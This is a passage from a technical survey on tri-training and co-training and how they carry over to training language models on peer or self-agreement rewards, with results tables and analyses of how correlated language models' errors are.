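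Tri-training became compute-intensive with neural networks, because it requires training three of them and running each on all the unlabelled data. *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (Ruder and Plank, 2018) introduced multi-task tri-training, which reduces the compute by using one network with three output layers. The body of the network turns the text into features, and each output layer makes its own prediction from them. When two layers agree on a label and the prediction is confident enough, the example is used with that label to train the third.

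If the output layers had the same weights, this would again be self-training. Ruder and Plank therefore add a penalty to the training objective,

$$\|W_1^{\top} W_2\|_F^2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the first two layers and the expression is the sum of the squared entries of the product. It is zero if each set of weights in one layer is at right angles to each set in the other, as when the two layers rely on different features. The third layer differs because it trains only on pseudo-labels. This version took about a third of the memory of ordinary tri-training and trained five to six times as fast.

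The penalty separates the layers only within the features they share. One layer might rely on a feature for "excellent" and the other on a feature for "superb". Their weights would be at right angles, but both would misclassify the same sarcastic review. If the body of the network does not encode a negation, no output layer can correct for it.

Ruder and Plank tested the methods with labelled texts from one domain and unlabelled texts from another, so the assumption behind Zhou and Li's error estimate was false by design. Ruder and Plank's algorithms have no acceptance test. In one task, the networks learned from 2,000 labelled reviews of one type of product, such as books, and judged whether reviews of another type, such as kitchen goods, were positive. In the other, they learned part-of-speech tagging from newspaper text and applied it to emails, blogs and other web text.

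| Method | Review sentiment | Tagging, 10% of the labels | Tagging, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 76.14% | 89.14% | 90.80% |
| Self-training | 77.35% | 89.09% | – |
| Tri-training | 79.05% | 89.56% | 91.16% |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 77.58% | 89.70% | 91.01% |
| Multi-task tri-training | 79.15% | 89.21% | 90.71% |

Surprisingly, the 2005 method also beat three newer neural methods designed for changes of domain on the reviews, where the best of the three reached 78.39%. Tri-training clearly outperformed self-training on both tasks, whereas Søgaard had not found a clear advantage. The results may differ because the bigger network varies more between bootstrap samples, or because the harder task leaves more mistakes for the other models to correct.

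Multi-task tri-training had the best average on reviews, but only because of electronics, where it scored 81.45% against 78.60% for ordinary tri-training. On the other three product types, it scored lower by about a point or slightly less. On tagging, its results barely differed from those of training on the labelled data alone. It saves time and memory, but seems to make the learners somewhat more alike.

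Selecting by disagreement helped only in tagging with few labels. Ruder and Plank suggest it may not be useful when the domains are far apart. This fits the calculation above, because the pair is least reliable on the examples where the third learner disagrees, and a change of domain makes the pair even less reliable.

Ruder and Plank also looked at which words tri-training got right. In three of the five web domains, it did better than the starting network on words missing from the labelled text. But in all five it did worse on familiar words in an unfamiliar role, such as a word that the labelled text uses only as a noun and an email uses as a verb. In the emails, accuracy on those words fell from 11.1% to 10.0%. The three learners trained on different samples of the same labelled text, so none of them had seen the word in its new role. They presumably often agreed on the tag they had seen,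 which was wrong in this context, and passed it on.

FLORS, an older tagger whose hand-designed features describe the contexts a word appears in, handled these cases better in most domains. It also beat every version of tri-training on average, scoring 90.86% with a tenth of the labels and 91.66% with all of them, so better features helped more here than a better exchange of labels.

Pretraining on large amounts of text is another way to get better features. In the tagging task with all labels, Ruder and Plank found that starting from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it, raised accuracy from 90.34% to 90.80%. Tri-training without embeddings reached 90.70%, and the two together reached 91.16%. *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers* (2021) reports a larger gap between embeddings and tri-training for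 programs that work out the grammatical relations between words. With little labelled text in Hungarian, Uyghur, Vietnamese and English, pretrained embeddings beat tri-training by 2 to 5 points, and combining the two was again best in all four languages.

### Keeping three networks apart

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Tri-net for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*, did more to keep the learners different. Like multi-task tri-training, Tri-net is one network with a shared body and three branches. The branches differ in depth and internal design, and each starts from its own copy of the labelled set, in which random noise has changed the labels slightly. A label that puts 100% on "cat" might become 96% "cat" and 4% "dog" in one copy and 97% "cat" and 3% "ship" in another.

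The branches grow more alike as they train on each other's pseudo-labels, so Chen and colleagues retrain them every few rounds on these three noisy copies. To remove doubtful pseudo-labels, they also run the branches on each example nine times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and discard the label if the answer changes more than three times.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, Tri-net's three branches together had a test error rate of 15.42% before they exchanged any labels, and the final error rate was 8.45%. Removing any one of the three techniques (the noisy labels, the return to them, or the removal of doubtful pseudo-labels) made the result worse. Self-training achieved a lower error rate of 7.2% with the same number of labels in 2019 work by Arazo and colleagues, who trained a single network on blended images and its own pseudo-labels, though the two training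 set-ups differed in other ways.

The noisy labels did not always make the branches more different. They lowered the share of images on which all three branches initially agreed from 81.5% to 80.0% on CIFAR-10, but raised it from 85.7% to 86.5% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The joint error rate fell in both cases, so some of the benefit probably came from making each branch less overconfident.

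### What the labelled examples do

Tri-training does not need a second view, but it depends on labelled examples throughout. The initial learners train on these examples, which determines which name each class gets and makes it likely that a majority is right. The original algorithm also keeps the labelled examples in every learner's training set. They also provide an estimate of how often two learners are wrong together, which can be used to prevent a learner from training on a bad set of pseudo-labels.

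Unlabelled examples can't replace labelled ones in those last two roles. If all three learners make the same mistakes, the algorithm could meet its other stopping rule, that no learner changes any more, without correcting them. The mistakes would show up in the estimated error on a labelled set that the learners have not memorised.

The later versions use the labelled set less. In Søgaard's largest round, true labels made up less than 4% of each learner's training set, and no error estimate limited the rest. Ruder and Plank's third output layer trains only on pseudo-labels once the exchange begins, though their review experiments still set aside 200 labelled reviews from the new domain for validation.

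## How language models turn exchanged labels into rewards

The most direct descendant of co-training uses a language model only as a source of labels. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, Rahman and Caragea (2025) had a language model label a large set of texts once, then trained two much smaller classifiers on those labels and a few true ones. The classifiers exchange estimates of how much to trust each label they already have, whereas Blum and Mitchell's learners gave each other labels.

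Each classifier starts by training on its own half of the labelled examples. After every pass through them, it records the probability it gives to the language model's label for each unlabelled text. The mean of these probabilities is its confidence $c$ in the label, and their standard deviation is its variability $v$. The two weights for a text are

$$\lambda_1 = c_1 + v_1, \qquad \lambda_2 = c_2 - v_2.$$

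The classifiers then train on the language model's labels. Classifier 1 multiplies its loss on each text by $\lambda_2$, and classifier 2 multiplies its loss by $\lambda_1$. If both have a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.4 on a text, classifier 1 gives it a weight of 0.1 and classifier 2 gives it a weight of 0.9. A doubtful label therefore mostly affects one classifier, which keeps the two different. At the end, both train on their true labels again, and the final prediction is the average of their outputs.

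On five collections of texts, the pair had an average error of 23.3%, compared with 25.0% for Phi-3, the language model that supplied the labels. The classifiers did better than Phi-3 on every collection except film reviews. Rahman and Caragea also tested variants on three of the collections:

| Variant | Average error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary co-training, without the language model's labels | 40.8% |
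| Two classifiers, all labels weighted equally | 37.2% |
| One classifier, using $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ at random for each text | 33.9% |
| Full method | 33.0% |
| Full method, with true labels instead of the language model's | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the language model's labels and from weighting them. The second classifier adds only 0.9 points, and some of that may come from averaging two outputs.

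### What replaces views, labels and examples

In the reward methods, the language model is itself the learner. Most parts of the classical methods have a counterpart, but three usually have none:

| Co-training and tri-training | Rewards for agreement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Second view of an example | Paraphrase of the question, older copy of the model, or separate model | Nobody designed the sources to be independent |
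| Confident label | Most common answer among the rollouts | A vote has a winner even when confidence is low |
| Added training example | Rewarded rollout | The model wrote the text itself |
| Small labelled set at the start | Pretraining | Nobody chose it for this task |
| True labels in later rounds | Usually none | Nothing contradicts a shared mistake |
| Tri-training's acceptance test | Usually none | Every vote counts, however unreliable |
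| Abstention on doubtful examples | Usually none | Every question gets a target answer |

The choice of second view can greatly affect how much training helps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares three targets for training a small Qwen model. Training on the model's own majority answer raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 1.5 points. Training on the consensus of other models raised it by 4.5 points, and training on the correct answer raised it by 5.5. But on two other tests, accuracy fell slightly with both kinds of consensus.

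Pretraining replaces the labelled set as the way to make the first pseudo-labels better than chance, but it doesn't show which of them are wrong. *TRUER* (2026) brings back some true labels by training a separate corrector on labelled problems from another source. That training emphasises cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right, and the corrector then adjusts the rewards on new, unlabelled problems. In every configuration tested, this beat plain majority-vote rewards and came closer to the results of training with the correct answers.

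In *CoVerRL* (2026), the model also learns to check solutions and discards majority answers that fail the check. This is similar to tri-training's acceptance test, but that test relied on labelled examples, whereas the checker, like the solver, learns from pseudo-labels. The model may therefore make the same mistake when checking a solution as when producing it.

Dropping abstention has a less obvious cost. If a share $f$ of the rollouts matches the target, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of

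$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

When two of eight rollouts match, each gets +1.73, for a total of 3.46. When seven match, each gets +0.38, for a total of 2.65. A barely supported answer therefore has more effect than a nearly unanimous one, the reverse of the classical practice of trusting confident labels first. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies this problem and restores abstention. Its method rewards the leading answer only if that answer has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. Otherwise, the model learns only from answers the method labels as wrong.

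The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Copying an answer and reinforcing one

A classifier trained on a pseudo-label learns to give that label even if it had previously assigned it a probability near zero, but a reward can only make a language model more likely to repeat an answer it has just produced. If none of the model's rollouts contains the target answer, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

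Suppose the answer is a single choice and the model gives the target answer with probability $p$. Training the model to copy the label increases $\log p$, and the gradient on the target answer's logit is proportional to $1-p$. Training with a reward of 1 for the target answer and 0 for any other increases $p$, so the average gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the target answer | Chance that 8 rollouts include it | Push from copying | Average push from the reward |
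|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the small pushes larger, but it can't help when no rollout contains the answer.

A reward reinforces only answers that the model itself gives, so it can't teach the model a peer's wrong answer that the model never gives. A classifier trained on the peer's labels would learn that answer. But a reward can teach a correct answer only if the model already gives it occasionally. In classical co-training, one learner could teach the other to label examples that the other had no basis for labeling.

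Researchers disagree about how strict the limit is in practice, even when the reward uses correct answers. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), several studies found that reinforcement learning makes a model more accurate on its first attempt, but the original model solves more problems when both get many attempts. Zhou (2026) suggests in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that rare correct solutions may disappear during training because they appear in too few groups of rollouts to be reinforced.

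*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that the starting model did not, while the reverse was true of only one. The gap between the two models was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of the 33 with more attempts.

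A model can get past the limit on one question by learning from other questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much of the change in a model's answer to a question comes from training on that question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, the share was below 1%, because all questions update the same weights. In the first training batch of one Qwen model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but an update based on majority votes made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. An answer that the model almost never gives can therefore become common enough to earn a reward later, as long as the errors on the other questions don't all push in the same direction.

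Another solution is to return to copying. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) trains several models on the same questions. If all of one model's rollouts fail and another model has solved the problem, the first model trains directly on the successful solution. This requires a program that can verify the solution, so it doesn't work when the correct answer is unknown.

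### Co-rewarding: a paraphrase or an older copy

Zhang and colleagues keep GRPO and change only where the target answer comes from. For the first version of Co-rewarding, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every training question with new wording and a new setting but the same answer. The model in training then writes eight rollouts for the original and eight for the paraphrase. Let $a_k$ and $a'_k$ be the answers in the two groups, and $\hat a$ and $\hat a'$ the most common answer in each. The rewards cross over:

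$$r_k = \mathbf{1}\{a_k = \hat a'\}, \qquad r'_k = \mathbf{1}\{a'_k = \hat a\}.$$

GRPO turns each group's rewards into advantages separately, and the model trains on both groups.

In the first worked example, the correct answer was 7 and the eight rollouts answered 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9, 15 and 20. If the rollouts for a paraphrase answer 7, 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 9 and 15, their most common answer, 7, becomes the target for the original question. This corrects the model on the original wording, because the two correct rollouts get +1.73 and the three 12s get −0.58. But the target for the paraphrase is 12, the most common answer to the original, which misleads the model on that wording by giving the two 12s +1.73 and the four correct rollouts −0.58.

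If each group were rewarded for matching its own majority, the model would become more likely to answer 12 to the original and 7 to the paraphrase. Crossed rewards prevent this by making the leading answer in each group less likely unless it also leads in the other. However, because the same model answers both versions, 12 could quite possibly lead in both groups, and the result would then be the same as self-training.

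In the second version, the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, called the teacher. If $\tilde a$ is the most common answer among eight rollouts from the teacher, the reward and the update of the teacher's weights $\tilde\theta$ at step $t$ are

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}\{a_k = \tilde a\}, \qquad \tilde\theta_t = \alpha_t \tilde\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights of the model in training. The factor $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. After 200 steps, roughly the length of a run on the smaller training set, the original model still makes up over a third of the teacher. The teacher thus keeps some influence from pretraining in the pseudo-labels, much as tri-training keeps its labelled examples in every training set. A third version combines the other two, taking the crossed majority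 answers from the teacher.

The first version closely resembles co-training, but Zhang and colleagues don't cite Blum and Mitchell. They say it was inspired by SimCLR and InfoNCE, both from contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same input in similar ways. They say the second version was inspired by BYOL and DINO, in which a network learns from a slowly updated copy of itself, and by Co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other.

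They trained three models on two sets of mathematics problems: MATH, with 7,500 questions, and DAPO-14k, with about 14,100. Accuracy on MATH-500 was as follows, with the source of the target answer at the top of each column:

| Model and training set | Before training | Correct answer | Own majority | Paraphrase | Teacher | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 72.4% | 82.6% | 79.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
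| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 71.2% | 78.6% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 39.2% | 47.0% | 46.8% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 72.4% | 86.6% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO-14k | 71.2% | 83.6% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k | 39.2% | 49.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% | 49.8% | 48.6% |

On MATH, Co-rewarding performed about as well as training with correct answers, and better for the Llama model. On DAPO-14k, training with correct answers beat the best version of Co-rewarding by 4 to 5 points for both Qwen models.

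On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen3-8B reached 94.0% when trained with the teacher but only 87.2% when trained with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is easy enough for training to draw out abilities the model already has. The model scored 27.8% before training, so much of the gain probably came from learning to present its answers in the expected format.

A comparison with ordinary majority voting on the original questions and paraphrases together shows how much crossing the answers contributes. For Qwen3-8B trained on MATH, crossing raised accuracy from 80.2% to 81.2% on MATH-500 and from 93.5% to 93.7% on GSM8K. For the Llama model, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points on MATH-500 but lowered it by 1.1 points on GSM8K. So some of the first version's advantage comes from having twice as many questions.

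The first version uses no correct answers, but it does depend on a separate model that is capable enough to paraphrase the questions. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B for this task lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 81.2% to 79.2%. With Qwen3-1.7B, which successfully paraphrased only 27% of the questions, accuracy fell to 78.2%.

The methods differ more in stability than in their best scores. Majority voting reached 73.4% with Qwen3-4B before the run collapsed, and accuracy afterwards was 2.8%. In one example, a model trained on its own majority votes correctly worked out the answer 142 but gave 0 as its final answer. If a model answers 0 to everything, its answers to a question and to a paraphrase of it always match, so using each as the label for the other can't expose the problem, whereas labels from a teacher that still answers properly give no reward for 0.

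This may be why the paraphrase version was stable on MATH but also collapsed on DAPO-14k, while the teacher version stayed stable on both. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that the paraphrases differed more from the original questions in MATH than in DAPO-14k. Their measurements support this, but two training sets are too few to settle it. The teacher also has to keep learning. When Zhang and colleagues froze it at the starting model, Qwen3-8B trained on DAPO-14k scored 78.0% on MATH-500 instead of 80.6%.

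### Peer-Predictive Self-Training: weighted text instead of a reward

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both co-training and tri-training. In its method, three models answer each question in turn. The first is given only the question, the second also gets the first response, and the third gets the question and both earlier responses. The last response, $y_N$, serves as the reference for the others, on the assumption that a model given the other attempts will usually do better. The answers are therefore dependent by design, and an early mistake can influence every later one.

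Each earlier model $i$ gets a score for its response $y_i$ to the question $x$. The score is the pointwise mutual information between its response and the last one, which measures how much the model's own response raises the probability it gives to the last response:

$$s_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x).$$

A temperature $\tau$, set to 3, then turns the score into a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_i/\tau}}.$$

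If a model's response makes the last response about 20 times as probable, $s_i$ is 3 and the weight is $1/(1+e) = 0.27$. If it doesn't change that probability, the weight is 0.5. If it makes the last response one-twentieth as probable, the weight is 0.73.

Model $i$ then trains on its own response, with the loss multiplied by $w_i$. The last model trains on its own response at full weight, and the order of the models changes at random for each pass through the questions. No response receives a reward or a negative advantage. Every update makes the model's own response more probable, and the weight only determines by how much.

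Feng and colleagues describe a large weight as a correction that moves a model towards the group's answer, but the formula doesn't clearly do that. Suppose the last answer is 7, which is correct, and the weight is 0.27 for a response ending in 7 and 0.73 for one ending in 12. Because each model trains on its own text, the update reinforces the wrong response nearly three times as strongly as the right one. Any benefit must outweigh this effect, and may come from the later models, which write their responses after reading the others, or from training the last model at full weight.

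The method did improve accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three sets of problems. These are the averages over the three models:

| Problems | Before training | Ordinary self-training | Training on majority answers | Peer-Predictive Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations (SimulEq) | 15.6% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| MATH-500, whole-number answers only | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
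| Arithmetic word problems (MultiArith) | 64.5% | 64.7% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The average gains are 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 points. Individual gains range from 0.9 points for Gemma to 7.7 for Llama, both on the word problems, and repeated runs of a trained model typically differed by one to three points. Most of the improvement came in the first few of the five passes. Two Llama models of different sizes both improved when they trained together, so the method doesn't only transfer skill from a stronger model to a weaker one.

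None of the comparisons gives every response the same weight while keeping the rest of the method unchanged, so they can't show whether the mutual-information score helps. Feng and colleagues also trained the models on the test questions, though without the answers, so the gains may not extend to new questions.

Majority voting was a poor source of labels for these three models. Before training, their majority vote was right on 25.8% of the MATH-500 problems, while Qwen alone was right on 32.6%. On the word problems, the vote scored 72.9% and Qwen scored 85.8%. Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one, particularly if they make the same mistakes.

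## How far language models' errors are from independent

Anyone who has the correct answers to a set of questions can count how often two language models make the same mistakes. Comparing that count with the classical theorems takes some translation. In classification, many examples share a label, so one can ask whether one view predicts the other among all the course pages. A mathematics problem may have an answer that no other problem in the set shares, which leaves no such group to examine. The closest substitute is to ask whether the models go wrong independently, and with open-ended answers this means two things:

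- Across questions, one model's being right does not make the other more likely to be right.
- When both models are wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer.

When there are only two possible labels, two learners that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the reliability of their agreement depends on how often they are wrong together. Two models giving open-ended answers can both get a question wrong and still disagree.

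The first condition gives the models chances to correct each other, and the second keeps a peer-agreement reward from going to a shared mistake.

Running the models separately doesn't guarantee either condition. On a given question, the models' random word choices don't affect each other, but a hard question makes both models more likely to fail, and a misleading one can lead both to the same wrong answer.

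### Twelve pairs of models before training

Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of dependence before they trained any models on each other's answers. Each model gave one response to each of 500 harder problems from MATH. For twelve pairs, they then calculated Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e},$$

where $o$ is the share of problems on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $e$ is what that share would be if models with the same accuracies erred independently. Kappa is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always fail on the same problems.

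Pairs of models from different families, with separate architectures and training data, had a kappa between 0.31 and 0.42. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of responses from one model, had a kappa between 0.51 and 0.58. Using models from different families therefore reduces the dependence between errors, but leaves well over half of it.

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are both right on 31.8% of the problems and both wrong on 37.0%, and exactly one is right on the other 31.2%. Their average error rate is 52.6%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 0.526², or about 28%, of the problems. Their errors are therefore not independent, but the two models rarely give the same wrong answer, doing so on only 2.4% of the problems. They agree on 34.2% of the problems, and the shared answer is right in 31.8/34.2, or 93%, of those cases.

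The other partners that Yang and colleagues tried for Qwen2.5-3B did less well. The last column here follows from their figures in the same way:

| Partner | Kappa | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, new response | 0.56 | 22.0% | 37.4% | 4.4% | 90% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 24.2% | 36.8% | 4.2% | 90% |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 0.41 | 29.4% | 39.6% | 4.4% | 88% |
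| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.38 | 31.2% | 44.6% | 4.0% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 31.2% | 37.0% | 2.4% | 93% |

An answer that Qwen and Phi both give is slightly less likely to be correct than one that Qwen gives twice. Choosing a partner from a different model family lowers kappa, but it doesn't reliably make wrong answers coincide less often, and a weak partner gives fewer correct answers that could match. These differences are small, since 2.4% is 12 problems and 4.4% is 22.

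Kappa also doesn't show which model in a pair benefits. Phi and Llama have the same kappa with Qwen, and in both pairs exactly one model is right on 31.2% of problems. Qwen's accuracy, estimated from its two responses, is about 52%, which implies that Llama is right where Qwen is wrong on roughly 11% of problems, and Phi on roughly 4%. So Llama could correct Qwen almost three times as often as Phi could.

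Comparing models on one response per problem probably makes their errors look more independent than they are in training. Two responses from the same Qwen model differ in correctness on 22% of problems because of random sampling alone. In the reward methods, models exchange majority votes over many responses, and voting removes much of this randomness. Two majority votes from the same model would nearly always match, and votes from different models are probably also more correlated than their single responses.

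### Mistakes that agreement can't reveal

*LLMs as a Jury* combines the two kinds of dependence in a simple model. It describes a panel of $M$ language models by their average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and the shared-misconception rate $s$. A question's difficulty sets the probability that any panel member answers it correctly. Across questions, that probability follows a beta distribution with mean $a$ and just enough spread to produce the correlation $\rho$. A panel member that gets the question wrong gives one particular, tempting wrong answer with probability $s$, and otherwise a wrong answer that no other member gives.

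Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes in the same way. Such mistakes occur at a rate of

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

The product is the probability that all $M$ models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all choose the tempting answer. For two models, the formula becomes

$$s^2\left[(1-a)^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)\right].$$

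The Qwen and Llama pair fits this with $a = 0.474$, $\rho = 0.374$ and $s = 0.255$. Changing one number at a time shows what each kind of dependence does:

| | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 31% | 37% | 2.4% | 93% |
| Independent errors ($\rho = 0$) | 50% | 28% | 1.8% | 93% |
| Strong shared misconceptions ($s = 0.8$) | 31% | 37% | 23.7% | 57% |

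Removing the error correlation gives the models a chance to correct each other on half of the problems instead of a third. It doesn't make a shared answer more reliable, because correlated models are also right together more often. Shared misconceptions don't change how often the models have a chance to correct each other, but they make agreement almost useless as evidence that an answer is right.

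Error correlation also limits how much adding models lowers the floor. Suppose the models are 70% accurate and $s$ is 0.8. If their errors are independent, going from two models to four lowers the floor from 5.8% to 0.3%. With $\rho = 0.5$, the same change lowers it only from 12.5% to 5.1%.

The paper measured the floor for a panel of four much larger models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The tests included olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench), graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge with up to ten options per question (MMLU-Pro).

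| Test | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The floor is higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA, although *LLMs as a Jury* presents shared mistakes as a problem mainly for science and general knowledge. GPQA's floor is low partly because the panel seldom agrees on its questions. When the panel does agree, it is wrong 23% of the time, which is the rate that matters for training on the shared answer.

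The GPQA floor comes from only six questions. In two, the panel was right but the grader rejected the format, for example "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. The other three look like real shared mistakes. In one, every model linked an absorption line to hydrogen's 21 cm line, while the key named the cold interstellar gas. The panel's most common answer was right on only 36.9% of GPQA questions, which is surprisingly low for models of this strength, so strict grading may have affected other questions.

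The formula fails on MMLU-Pro, where it predicts a floor of 41.1%. When questions have a fixed list of options, wrong answers can cluster on several of them instead of one. Replacing $s^M$ with $\sum_j s_j^M$, where $s_j$ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the $j$-th most common mistake, lowers the prediction to 15.5%. Predicting the floor still requires labelled questions to measure accuracy, error correlation and the shares of wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* estimates that a few hundred are enough.

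For these larger models, the choice of family made less difference than in Yang and colleagues' pairs. The average error correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for three sizes of Qwen, and 0.47 for models from different families. On GSM8K and AIME 2025, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than those of models from different families.

### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

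The largest studies use multiple-choice questions, which limit how much wrong answers can differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

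More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression on HELM, the rate of agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when they had the same developer. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, and a shared architecture added 7.6.

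Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Cohen's kappa, applied to right and wrong, treats two models that give different wrong answers as alike. Their measure, CAPA, instead uses the probability $p_i(o)$ that model $i$ gives to each option $o$:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

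Here $D$ is the set of questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Treating each answer as certain and assuming that wrong answers never match by chance gives the Qwen and Llama pair a score of about 0.15 on this measure, compared with a kappa of 0.38.

Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. On both tests, similarity was higher among more accurate models. This trend was stronger for instruction-tuned models. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

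Both studies use a baseline in which every wrong option is equally attractive, which is rarely true of real questions. If two independent models choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they will pick the same one 54% of the time, not far below the 60% on HELM. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalyses Kim and colleagues' data with a baseline that allows questions to differ in difficulty. The excess correlation then becomes much weaker or even reverses. The result also depends on the models used to estimate the difficulties.

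Whether to subtract difficulty depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether two companies' models have inherited the same flaws should subtract it. But a peer-agreement reward is wrong whether two models choose the same wrong option because of their training data or because the option would tempt anyone. The classical theorems also condition on the label and not on difficulty, so dependence that comes from difficulty still violates their assumption.

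Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide, which corrects for tempting options. They assumed that the two models fail independently, so their baseline does not correct for difficulty. The models still gave the same wrong answer more often than this baseline predicts.

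Their study also suggests a way to choose a peer without labelled questions. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much shorter two responses become when a program compresses them together, after correcting for which characters each contains. The excess of shared errors averaged 0.167, out of a maximum of 1, among the pairs of models whose text was most alike by this measure, and 0.086 among the least alike. Differences in the responses' meaning had almost no effect. The relationship between textual difference and shared errors is weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten sets.

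More recent models show the strongest dependence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used models as judges to choose the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were 91–93% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56.

When there are only two options, two judges that are both wrong must agree. If each judge is wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. An answer they share is then right 95% of the time instead of 99%, only slightly better than the 92% each achieves alone.

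Part of this correlation could come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so highly accurate judges appear to share errors. If 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges each make real errors on 5% of pairs, independently of each other, their measured error correlation would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the weak judges, whose own errors far outnumber the flipped labels.

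They also tried to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation among the strong judges stayed the same. But they measured difficulty by how often the weak judges failed, and the errors of weak and strong judges had a correlation of only 0.07. This measure therefore barely predicts what strong judges find difficult, so adjusting for it could remove little of the correlation among them.

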